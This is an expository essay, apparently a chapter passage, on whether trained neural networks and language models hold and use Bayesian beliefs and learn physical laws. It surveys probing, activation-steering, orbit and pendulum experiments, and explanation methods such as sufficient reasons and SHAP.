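Agarwal and colleagues built tests that do supply new evidence. In one, a secret rule matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, with each output used exactly once. The network receives the matched pairs one at a time and has to predict the output for each new input. Every sequence has a new rule, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules, so the network can't succeed by memorizing them.

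Suppose the network has seen 15 pairs. Five outputs remain unused, and 120 rules are still possible. Each unused output is the right answer under 24 of them, so each has a probability of 0.2. The entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, equals log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. After one more pair, four outputs remain and the entropy falls to 2 bits.

The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 2.67 million parameters. On 2,000 new rules, the entropy of its predictions differed from the correct value by an average of 0.003 bits. Two different predictions can have the same entropy, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence, which is zero only if all the probabilities match. The divergence was only about 0.0008 nats for inputs that had not yet appeared in the sequence.

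This test is easier than the number of rules suggests. A network can get every probability right without representing a single complete rule, by excluding the outputs that have already appeared and dividing the probability equally among the rest. Producing the correct posterior predictive is therefore weak evidence that the network contains separate hypotheses.

A second test uses hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols, where crossing off symbols doesn't work. Each sequence comes from a new model and starts with a header that encodes the model's probabilities, which the network has to combine with the symbols it observes. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 observations had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits at that length. Its error was 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 observations and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50, with no sudden jump after the twentieth observation.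 Renumbering the hidden states made almost no difference, as one would expect if the network had learned the updating procedure instead of associating particular state numbers with particular outcomes.

The researchers also trained a version whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier positions. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length, so both networks would have looked like good Bayesian predictors if tested only at that length. On longer sequences, its error rose to 0.56 bits at length 30 and 1.79 bits at length 50.

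The paper is inconsistent about what the network learned to predict in this test, giving the next symbol in one passage and the hidden state in another. If it was the hidden state, training directly rewarded the network for computing the belief. The result would still show that a transformer can learn to update beliefs, but not that it does so when it only has to predict the next symbol.

### Which networks succeeded

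Agarwal and colleagues compared four kinds of network. Mamba, like an LSTM, carries an internal state from step to step, but the input has more control over how the state changes. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a simple feed-forward network that receives the whole sequence at once. The researchers also added a recall test, in which the network sees 16 pairs of symbols, is then shown one symbol from a pair, and has to give the other.

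| Network | Matching rules: entropy error | Hidden Markov models: entropy error | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | at chance |

The LSTM did well on the matching rules, where evidence only accumulates because an output stays ruled out once it has appeared. In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state can change at every step, so the network has to update its belief for that possible change as well as for new evidence. The LSTM did no better at this than the MLP. The LSTM's final-layer activations varied almost entirely along one direction, which had practically no relation to the correct uncertainty.

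The LSTM's failure to update its beliefs properly gives some support to Le Mouël and colleagues, who also used an LSTM. But Mamba, which has a recurrent memory too, had the lowest error on the hidden Markov models. Its final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. The claim that networks with recurrent memory can't revise beliefs is therefore too broad.

It may even be too broad for LSTMs. Agarwal and colleagues limit their result to the way they trained the networks, with good reason. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits, over 600 times that of the transformer of almost the same size that they had optimized for hidden Markov models. A better-trained LSTM might also have done much better. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) found that the hidden states of recurrent networks trained to choose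 actions, not to predict symbols, carried a great deal of information about the correct beliefs.

Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they used small networks and artificial tasks, and that it is an open question whether large language models contain similar structures. Their main claim is about how the networks map inputs to outputs. They also looked inside the networks and found that removing any layer of the transformer increased its error on the matching rules more than tenfold. This shows that every layer contributed to the answer, but not that any layer contained a posterior.

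### Reading beliefs from activations

Shai and colleagues looked inside transformers for the posterior over hidden states. They trained the transformers only to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, so the training data did not include the hidden states.

With three hidden states, every belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. The researchers chose a process called Mess3 because its possible beliefs form an intricate fractal inside the triangle, which a network is unlikely to reproduce by accident. They calculated the correct belief for every input sequence and recorded 64 activations from the transformer's final layer. Then they fitted a linear probe, a set of weighted sums that convert the activations into estimates of the three probabilities.

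The probe reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on 20 percent of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences and fitted the probe again, its estimates collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe wasn't producing the fractal from arbitrary numbers. The pattern emerged gradually as the network trained.

For Mess3, beliefs that are far apart also give very different predictions for the next symbol, so the probe might have found only those predictions. In the 0–1–random cycle, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. After either 1, 0 or 0, 1, the next symbol has a 1/2 chance of being 0. But the symbol after that has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second. A predictor that kept only the next-symbol probability would lose this difference.

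Shai and colleagues tested a more complicated process with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information about symbols beyond the next one, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol. This information was spread across the layers, and the final layer did not contain all of it.

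### Whether the network uses the belief

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that later layers use it. For example, a probe might recover a patient's age from a network's activations even if age had no effect on the predicted disease. To test whether later layers use a belief, researchers have to replace it with another in the activations and check whether the output changes in accordance with Bayes's rule.

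Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied a transformer trained on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about both agents almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992), and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the activations. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. This moved the transformer's prediction about 98 percent of the way from the original prediction to the correct one for the new belief. A partial replacement produced an intermediate prediction.

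Keeping the beliefs separate also takes fewer numbers. If one agent has 3 possible states and the other has 6, a joint belief covers 18 combinations and needs 17 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Two separate beliefs need only 2 + 5, or 7. A Bayesian network similarly needs fewer numbers when it represents only the direct connections between variables. The transformer learned to separate the beliefs during training, without anyone labelling the parts.

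This is strong evidence that a trained predictor can contain a posterior and rely on it, but Ehrlich and colleagues could steer the network effectively for only some of the processes they tried.

A transformer may update beliefs differently from the step-by-step calculation for the three-symbol cycle, because it can use all the earlier symbols at every position and doesn't have to carry a single belief forward. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention performs a partial form of Bayesian updating in parallel. They adjusted the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute, and the adjusted equations predicted the patterns inside the network in detail. Someone who looks only for the step-by-step calculation could therefore miss the updating.

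### Language models given unfamiliar data

Large language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed that this is implicit Bayesian inference. In their theory, many hidden Markov models could have produced a text, and the prompt is evidence about which one did. A list of countries, each followed by its capital, would raise the probability of a hidden Markov model that produces such pairs, and the language model would then give the capital of the next country.

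This is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody knows the correct prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test for the martingale property, which exact Bayesian predictions have whatever the prior. An observer whose predictions have this property can't expect her next prediction to be higher or lower, on average, than her present one.

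If a coin drawn from the earlier bag of 500 fair and 500 two-headed coins lands heads once, the next toss has a 5/6 chance of being heads. If that toss is heads, the chance for the following toss rises to 9/10, and if it is tails, the chance falls to 1/2. The average chance for the following toss is still 5/6 (5/6 × 9/10 + 1/6 × 1/2). If a language model's probability of heads rose on average as it generated its own tosses, its predictions would not be Bayesian under any prior over coins. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) cites the work by Falck, Wang and Holmes as a counterpoint to the common view that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian.

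Artificial data allow a more direct test. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Most of the hidden Markov models were new, so the language models are unlikely to have been trained on their output. Predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes then recovered the correct beliefs well, with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

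Those values somewhat overstate how much the models had inferred. For most kinds of process, beliefs were also surprisingly easy to recover when the researchers used simplified strings in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it. Recovery was generally better with the real strings, though not for every process. The models also predicted less well than the probes suggest. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a calculation that used only the last three to five symbols. The activations seem to contain information that the model doesn't fully use in its predictions.

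Balcells and colleagues next replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied and were about as accurate as the unmodified model's normally were. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

Even so, the edit might work only because a belief also contains the probabilities for the next symbol. In the three-symbol cycle, a clean test would replace the belief after 1, 0 with the belief after 0, 1. The predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 should stay at 1/2, while the probability that the one after it is 0 should rise from 1/4 to 1. Balcells and colleagues found that they could change the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next symbol and detect the change in later layers. It is unresolved whether that part influences predictions further ahead.

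### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Researchers can also train a language model to imitate Bayesian inference. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight recommendation task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). A user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the user preferred. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the recommendations of an explicit Bayesian program and another on the user's true choices.

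When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both copies, the one trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on the true choices. The original model's agreement rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing. The comparison favours the first copy, because it was trained on the program's own answers. But the first copy also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave an average of 52 percent of the probability to the program's second choice and 17 percent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the other copy.

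True answers were worse training material because the data were limited. Each true choice partly reflects preferences that the model could not yet have inferred, so it is a noisier training target than a recommendation based only on the available evidence. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss would lead a model trained on true answers to the posterior predictive.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could recover beliefs about the user's preferences from both copies, though more accurately from the one trained on the program's recommendations. They then inserted activations typical of a strong preference, for example for cheap flights, and checked whether each copy's recommendation changed exactly when the program's would have. The copy trained on the program scored 77 percent, and the copy trained on true choices scored 52 percent, which is close to chance. The score gave equal weight to cases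 where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same.

The same edit stopped working in the upper layers, where a probe could still recover the belief but the belief no longer affected the answer. The belief probably affected the answer earlier, in the middle layers, and remained in the activations afterwards.

The researchers also fed the recovered beliefs into the explicit formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the Bayesian program rose by 2 percentage points for the copy trained on the program and by 9 points for the copy trained on true choices. The second copy therefore contained useful information about the user that it did not fully use in its recommendations.

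### Stated probabilities and choices

A language model can also state a probability, which may not match what it does. Suppose a patient should be treated if her risk of a disease is above 30 percent, and the correct estimate of her risk is 40 percent. A model that reports a risk of 20 percent but recommends treatment has made the right decision, although the risk it reported would support not treating her.

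Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured such mismatches. They gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, from which the models could work out the correct probability for a new case. In separate prompts, they asked for that probability and for decisions with different penalties for each kind of mistake. With no features or only one, GPT-5.5 made no errors that carried a penalty when it could reason before answering, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or two Gemini models. With more features, the models made errors, mostly because the probabilities they stated were wrong.

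When GPT-5.5 had to answer without reasoning first, its decisions often did not follow from its probabilities. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, it chose the action implied by that probability only 87 to 90 percent of the time. With moderate reasoning, it did so reliably.

Some of the stated probabilities may have been wrong because the models' answers reflected different assumptions from the researchers'. For the benchmark, the researchers assumed that only the number of features present mattered. The errors became smaller when they scored the answers on the assumption that it mattered which features were present. A Bayesian with a different prior would also have given answers that differed from the benchmark.

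Training on decisions alone improved the decisions but not the stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models learned a shortcut that bypassed the probability. Training may instead have improved an internal estimate that the models did not report, and their outputs alone can't rule this out. In either case, a good decision doesn't show that the model relied on the probability it stated.

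### When a posterior is an operative reason

A posterior inside a network is an operative reason for an output if the network used it to produce that output. The best evidence of such use is that replacing the posterior changes the output as Bayes's rule requires. The small transformers that Ehrlich and colleagues could steer meet this standard, and the flight model trained on Bayesian recommendations meets it in part. The copy of that model trained on true choices contains beliefs that would support good recommendations, but there is little evidence that it uses them.

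These results contradict the claim, in the appendices by Le Mouël and colleagues, that a network has no hypotheses. In the networks that responded to the edits, some combinations of activations function as probabilities of hidden states, although nobody named them. The weaker claim, that a network doesn't display its hypotheses, is still true. Researchers could read the beliefs only because they had chosen the hidden states themselves and could calculate the correct posterior for every sequence.

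Delphi-2M's activations may contain something like the probability that a patient has an undetected tumour, but nobody can train a probe on the correct probabilities because they are not known. Researchers could train a probe on later diagnoses instead, but it might find only the risk that the model already predicts.

Even if researchers found such a probability, it would give a doctor little to check. "The network's estimate of a hidden tumour is high" is an operative reason if the estimate affected the prediction, but she would also need to know which diagnoses had raised the estimate, and whether it would fall if one of them turned out to be wrong.

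## Accurate prediction without the law behind the data

A network may track a hidden state and still predict wrongly when conditions change. Critics expect this because they think a network learns the pattern in its training data but not the law that produced it. Le Mouël and colleagues support this view with a simulated oscillator, a body that swings back and forth while friction slows it and an outside force drives it.

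### An oscillator under a new force

Le Mouël and colleagues trained an LSTM on the motion of a simulated oscillator from time 0 to time 40, with about 5 percent noise, while the force kept a steady rhythm. The network reproduced this motion closely. At time 40, the force changed in strength and frequency, but the equation of motion stayed the same. From then on, the network made predictions from its own earlier outputs, and these drifted away from the true motion in both timing and size. The researchers conclude that it had learned the statistics of one regime instead of the mechanism. They give no error figures, and a single run on one simulated system can illustrate the problem but can't serve as a benchmark.

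Displacement is the only measurement they describe, and they never list the force among the network's inputs. If the network did not receive the force, the drift can't show whether it had learned the law. Suppose the equation of motion is:

acceleration + 0.2 × velocity + displacement = F cos(ωt)

Here F is the strength of the force and ω its frequency. With F = 1 and ω = 0.5, the body settles into swinging 1.32 to either side. With F = 2 and ω = 2, the swings shrink to 0.66 and come four times as often. A physicist who knew the equation exactly, but did not know that the force had changed, would keep predicting slow swings of 1.32.

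The training data may also have been too uniform to reveal the equation. Once the swing is steady, any stiffness and any damping fit the record equally well, as long as the unseen force has a suitable strength and timing. Only the first few swings, before the motion settles, would help to narrow down the stiffness and damping.

Le Mouël and colleagues deny that numerical instability caused the drift, but they don't describe a run in which the network took its own outputs as inputs under the old force. Such a run would have shown how much of the drift came from feeding errors back in.

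### The same kind of test with the force supplied

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, ran a similar test in which the networks did receive the force. They adapted six video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each network received a first picture and a record of the ceiling's motion, and had to produce 12 seconds of video in 2-second steps. Each later step started from the network's own previous output, so errors could build up as they could for the LSTM. The training loss contained no physics, and before this training none of the six produced a normal swing.

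The researchers then halved, switched or stopped the shaking after 6 seconds, producing 63 altered cases. They counted a network as following a change if its error was less than half the size of the true effect and the predicted effect went in the right direction overall. A network whose prediction did not change would have failed every time. Five of the six networks followed between 53 and 63 of the changes, and the sixth followed 27.

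Five networks also reproduced a subtler effect, the increase in a pendulum's period as its swing widens. The period is 7.1 percent longer for a swing of 60 degrees than for one of 10. The lamps in the training videos rarely swung far enough for this to matter, and the effect accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement. A network that had only copied the most common motion would probably not have reproduced it.

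The missing input explains only part of the contrast with the oscillator. Li and colleagues trained their networks on many kinds of shaking, using 5,206 videos based on 91 earthquake records and 15 buildings, while the LSTM was trained on one steady force. They also say that a network has learned a law if its output obeys the law in unseen cases, whatever happens inside it. By that standard, a network can learn a law even if no one can find the law in its weights.

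### The orbit experiment

Planetary orbits are a harder test because people could predict them well long before they could explain them. Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived these ellipses from a force that grows with the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained on orbits learns only to predict them, as Kepler's description allows, or also learns Newton's force law.

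Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems held back from training. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers fine-tuned it, training it a little further on a new task. They reasoned that if it had learned the right mechanics, it should need only a few examples to learn quantities that depend on them. In one test, they created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the network often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers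 for similar ones. In another test, they gave it 1 percent of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other solar systems. A program then searched for a formula that used the masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r to fit the network's predictions. The researchers repeated the search on five samples, each standing for a galaxy.

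| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. They are probably a sign that the predictions followed no simple law, since the program has to return a formula whether or not a sensible one exists.

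For comparison, the researchers applied the same procedure to a method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted from the two most similar known cases, a very crude form of interpolation. It recovered Newton's law in all five samples. Predicting from similar examples was therefore enough to recover the law, provided that the method compared them on the right quantities.

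The comparison was not quite fair, but that can't explain the whole failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which nobody could have worked out from the positions alone because it has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers eased this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the motion, and the search then returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planets' masses no longer mattered.

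### Two replies about gravity

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues presented the positions. Their transformer received coordinates as labels for 7,000 bins along each axis rather than as numbers, and at the start of training the labels of neighbouring bins were no more related than any others. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, they could recover the coordinates from its labels only roughly (R² of 0.86). A network with only rough coordinates will struggle to calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

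New transformers were trained on plain coordinates. At first, when a network ran on its own outputs, small errors grew so fast that the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, although the physics had not changed. Adding noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The same growth of errors may partly explain the LSTM's drift.

The resulting networks predicted well but still did not encode forces precisely. They began to encode them precisely when the researchers restricted how many past positions a network could use.

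| Quantity recovered from the network | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

With a long record, the network encoded Kepler's ellipse, and with a short one it encoded Newton's force. The reason is partly arithmetical. For small time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

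A network that receives only two positions must compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, to predict the next position correctly. This makes the result less surprising, but the network still has to learn how acceleration depends on distance, which is the relationship Newton's law describes.

The networks with long records did not calculate forces precisely, but they made more accurate predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian networks would work in situations far outside their training.

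If a collision slowed a planet, no single ellipse would fit the positions from both before and after the collision, but a network that used only the last two positions could recover once both came from the new orbit. The same network would fail if the sun became lighter, because two positions are not enough to determine the sun's mass. A network could infer the change from a longer record if it had trained on suns of different masses. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, but Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass.

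In a second reply, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a network by fine-tuning it damages what the test is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. The probe recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even in conditions outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had lost information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and relied instead on constants such as mass.

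Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a supernova simulation badly, and probes on the unchanged networks also did poorly, as they should. Full fine-tuning still gave energy estimates with an average error of about 18 percent, apparently because the extra training had taught the network the task.

This reply weakens the claim that a network trained to predict orbits encodes nothing about gravity. But the fine-tuned network's force predictions were still wrong, and Vafa and colleagues chose their test because people usually adapt such networks to new tasks. They also object that a probe can't show which of several recoverable quantities a network uses. Better evidence would come from changing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match, as researchers did with beliefs in small transformers.

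Even a network that encodes the right force doesn't give its users the law. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart says that to understand why something happened, a person must have a correct explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to draw further conclusions from it, such as what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different. He argues that a network's prediction rarely provides this, because scientists typically don't know whether the network contains an explanation at all. He allows that they can still use networks as sources of evidence in a longer investigation. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew from Newton what to look for, and they acknowledge that they would lack this guide when probing an unfamiliar system.

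### A Bayesian with the wrong hypotheses

Explicit inference can also predict without the law behind the data when that law is not among its hypotheses. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a force weakens with distance, in units where the force is 1 at a distance of 1. Her only hypotheses are 1/r and 1/r³, which she considers equally probable, but the true law is 1/r². She measures the force four times at a distance of 2, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 0.1, and the average is exactly the true value, 0.25.

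The 1/r law predicts 0.5, which is 0.25 too high, and the 1/r³ law predicts 0.125, which is 0.125 too low. For errors of this kind, the likelihood ratio in favour of 1/r³ is:

exp(4 × (0.25² − 0.125²) / (2 × 0.1²)) = exp(9.375) ≈ 11,800

| Law | Force at 2 | Posterior with two laws | Posterior with all three | Force at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r | 0.5 | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.25 |
| 1/r² (true) | 0.25 | not considered | 95.8% | 0.0625 |
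| 1/r³ | 0.125 | 99.99% | 4.2% | 0.0156 |

After four measurements, she is 99.99 percent sure of 1/r³, a false law that predicts a quarter of the true force at a distance of 4. More measurements at a distance of 2 would make her even more confident, because Bayes's rule compares only the two hypotheses she listed, and 1/r³ fits those measurements better than the other does.

She can still find the mistake from her calculation. If 1/r³ were true, the average of four measurements would usually fall within about 0.05 of 0.125, but hers is off by 0.125, two and a half times that margin. A careful researcher would notice the poor fit and look for another law, although Bayes's rule doesn't require her to. If she adds 1/r² and gives all three laws equal priors, the same four measurements raise the posterior of 1/r² to almost 96 percent.

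In probabilistic inference, a law missing from the list of hypotheses is easy to add once somebody thinks of it, as with the bucket missing from the sprinkler network. Vafa and colleagues could tell that the forces their trained network predicted were wrong, but the network had no list of hypotheses where they could add the inverse-square law.

### Seeing and doing

A model can also have the right variables and probabilities and still mispredict what happens when somebody intervenes. Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Suppose a storm comes on 20 percent of days, and the barometer falls before 90 percent of storms and on 10 percent of other days. When it falls, the probability of a storm is 0.18/0.26, or about 69 percent.

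Now suppose somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down. This gives no information about the weather, so the probability of a storm is still 20 percent. To calculate this in a Bayesian network whose arrows follow causes, we remove the arrows into the barometer and fix its value. We leave every other table unchanged, including the storm's, so the answer is 20 percent.

A second network could have the arrow running from the barometer to the storm. In its tables, the barometer falls on 26 percent of days, and a storm follows in 69 percent of those cases and in about 3 percent of the others. Both networks give exactly the same probability for every combination of barometer and weather, so we can't use records of ordinary days to choose between them. But if we fix the barometer at a low reading in the second network, it predicts a storm with a probability of 69 percent. Both are proper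 probabilistic models with readable tables, but only the first correctly predicts what happens when someone pushes the needle.

The same limit applies to Delphi-2M, which learned from records of what happened. If a patient's digestive complaints raise the predicted risk of cancer because they are early signs of it, relieving them would not treat the cancer, even if the model predicted a lower risk for a record without them.

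Training data can include interventions that ordinary records lack. In the earthquake videos, the ceiling's motion came from recorded earthquakes and simulated buildings, and the lamp had no influence on it. Changing the shaking was therefore an intervention, and the training data already contained many like it, so a network could learn its effect by prediction alone. Pearl's objection applies when the causes in the data did not vary independently of everything else, as with the barometer, or did not vary at all, as with the oscillator's force.

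### Where the failures come from

To find the source of a failure, we can ask whether someone with the right hypotheses and the same data would also have failed. In the oscillator case, they would have failed if the inputs omitted the force. The remedy is to record the force and vary it during training. The false inverse-cube law came from a missing hypothesis, since the same measurements supported the right law once the researcher included it among the hypotheses. Resolving the barometer case requires either an experiment or prior knowledge of the direction of causation.

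The cause of the failure on orbits is harder to identify. The data contained enough information to work out how the planets accelerate, and transformers can encode the force. The problem therefore lay in how Vafa and colleagues represented the positions, in what the network learned to encode during training, or in the fine-tuning. The replies give evidence for each of these explanations.

When the examples don't determine a function's value at some input, a network may still return a definite value by interpolating, as the drug network did at a dose of 10. Li and colleagues found a more revealing failure when they showed the networks a single picture of a lamp held at 60 degrees, with no shaking. Only one network made the lamp swing with the right period, and only in three of four runs. Another, called Hunyuan, kept the lamp motionless at that angle. But when given 2 seconds of a real swing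 that ended in the same position, Hunyuan continued the swing, and the period correctly lengthened with the width of the swing. Every training video had begun with the lamp at rest, so the network had probably learned that a lamp in a first picture stays still until the ceiling moves. It could reproduce the law of the pendulum only from some starting points. A reader can see that the equation of motion applies from any angle, but users of the network have to find the exceptions by testing it.

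## Computing reasons from outside the model

Testing a network on many inputs can show where it fails, but not what a particular output depended on. Several methods, the strictest of which comes from logic, try to compute this without relying on the network's descriptions of itself.

### Characteristics that guarantee a decision

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, treat a classifier as a function that turns a list of yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision. Their main example decides who gets into a college. It uses four features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has a high grade point average (G) and has work experience (W). The classifier admits an applicant if:

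E and (not F, or G, or W)

Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has a low average and has work experience, so the classifier admits him. A sufficient reason for this decision is a smallest set of his characteristics that fixes it whatever his other characteristics are. Greg has two:

- He passed the exam and has applied before {E, not F}.
- He passed the exam and has work experience {E, W}.

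Passing the exam does not guarantee admission by itself, because the classifier rejects a first-time applicant who passed but has a low average and no experience. The set {E, not F, W} guarantees admission, but it isn't a smallest set, because removing either one of the last two items leaves a set that still guarantees admission.

Joining all the sufficient reasons with "or" gives the complete reason, which for Greg is E and (not F, or W). Passing the exam is part of both his sufficient reasons, so it is necessary. If he had failed it and nothing else had changed, he would have been rejected. Susan, a first-time applicant, passed the exam and has a high average but no experience. Her only sufficient reason is {E, G}. Darwiche and Hirth use the word "because" only in cases like hers, where there is a single sufficient reason.

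Sufficient reasons also avoid a weakness of removing one item at a time, the method used in Kyrimi and colleagues' trauma software. Removing only Greg's work experience or only his earlier application would not change the decision, so that method would list only the exam as a reason.

The definition refers only to inputs and decisions, so it applies to Bayesian and neural classifiers alike. Darwiche and Hirth obtained the admission rule from a Bayesian network, using a program to compile the network into a logical formula that gives the same decision for every possible applicant. Other programs do this for some types of neural network. A Bayesian network and a neural network that always make the same decisions have the same sufficient reasons.

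Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples treats everyone whose risk of disease is above 25 percent. A patient with a positive test and the symptom has a risk of 28.8 percent, and a patient with only one of the two has a risk below 5 percent. The sufficient reason for treating the first patient is {positive test, symptom}, and it is the same whether the 28.8 percent came from the Bayesian model with a prior and four rates or from the single unit with three numbers. The set doesn't show that the test carries more weight of evidence than the symptom, or how rare the disease is.

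In this sense, a trained predictor can have exact reasons for its decisions. But a sufficient reason guarantees only that the predictor will make the decision, not that the decision is correct. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second classifier that also accepts a rich hometown in place of high grades or experience. Passing the exam and coming from a rich hometown is then a sufficient reason for admission, although the hometown is no evidence that the applicant will be a good student.

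A sufficient reason is closer to an operative reason because it identifies what the decision depends on, but it leaves out how the classifier reached it. One program could check the exam and the earlier application first and admit Greg without looking at his work experience, while another could check his experience first. Both programs have the same two sufficient reasons for admitting him.

#### How far compilation scales

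Compilation can take a very long time, because a classifier with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion possible inputs. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, tested a faster method on 554 problems with 13 to 30 features each. With a limit of four hours per problem, it compiled 492, compared with 166 for the previous method. In one case, the time fell from nearly seven hours to 30 seconds. That classifier puts about 1.7 million of its 4.2 million possible inputs in one class, and the new method represented those 1.7 million inputs with a logical circuit of 2,453 parts.

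The new method also handles features and decisions with more than two values. In an invented example, a classifier distinguishes three types of a disease. It diagnoses type 2 in a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. One sufficient reason is high blood pressure with a normal heart rate, and the other is high blood pressure with a positive scan. In a more general version of the first reason, the diagnosis is type 2 whenever blood pressure is low or high and heart rate is normal or high. A doctor would see that the classifier treats low and high blood pressure alike when heart rate isn't low, and could object if that makes no medical sense.

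The circuit also shows what would have produced a different diagnosis. For example, the classifier would have diagnosed type 0 if the patient's heart rate had been low and her blood pressure low or normal.

The running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. Zhang and Darwiche note that researchers have used this approach on binary neural networks, whose units take only two values. Delphi-2M takes dated diagnoses and outputs rates, so it is much less like a yes-or-no formula. For large networks, people mostly use methods that run the model on a sample of altered inputs. Zhang and Darwiche point out that these methods scale better but give approximate explanations without guarantees.

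### Dividing an output among its inputs

SHAP, the method behind the published explanation of the pancreatic cancer estimate, computes reasons from outside the model. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline input and changes the features to their actual values one at a time. It credits each change in the output to the feature that caused it, then averages the credit over all orders in which the features could be changed.

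Suppose the baseline for Greg is a first-time applicant who failed the exam and has a low average and no experience. The classifier rejects this applicant. Greg differs from the baseline in three features, which can be changed one at a time in six orders.

| Order of changes | Change that produces admission |
|---|---|
| Exam, earlier application, experience | Earlier application |
| Exam, experience, earlier application | Experience |
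| Earlier application, exam, experience | Exam |
| Earlier application, experience, exam | Exam |
| Experience, exam, earlier application | Exam |
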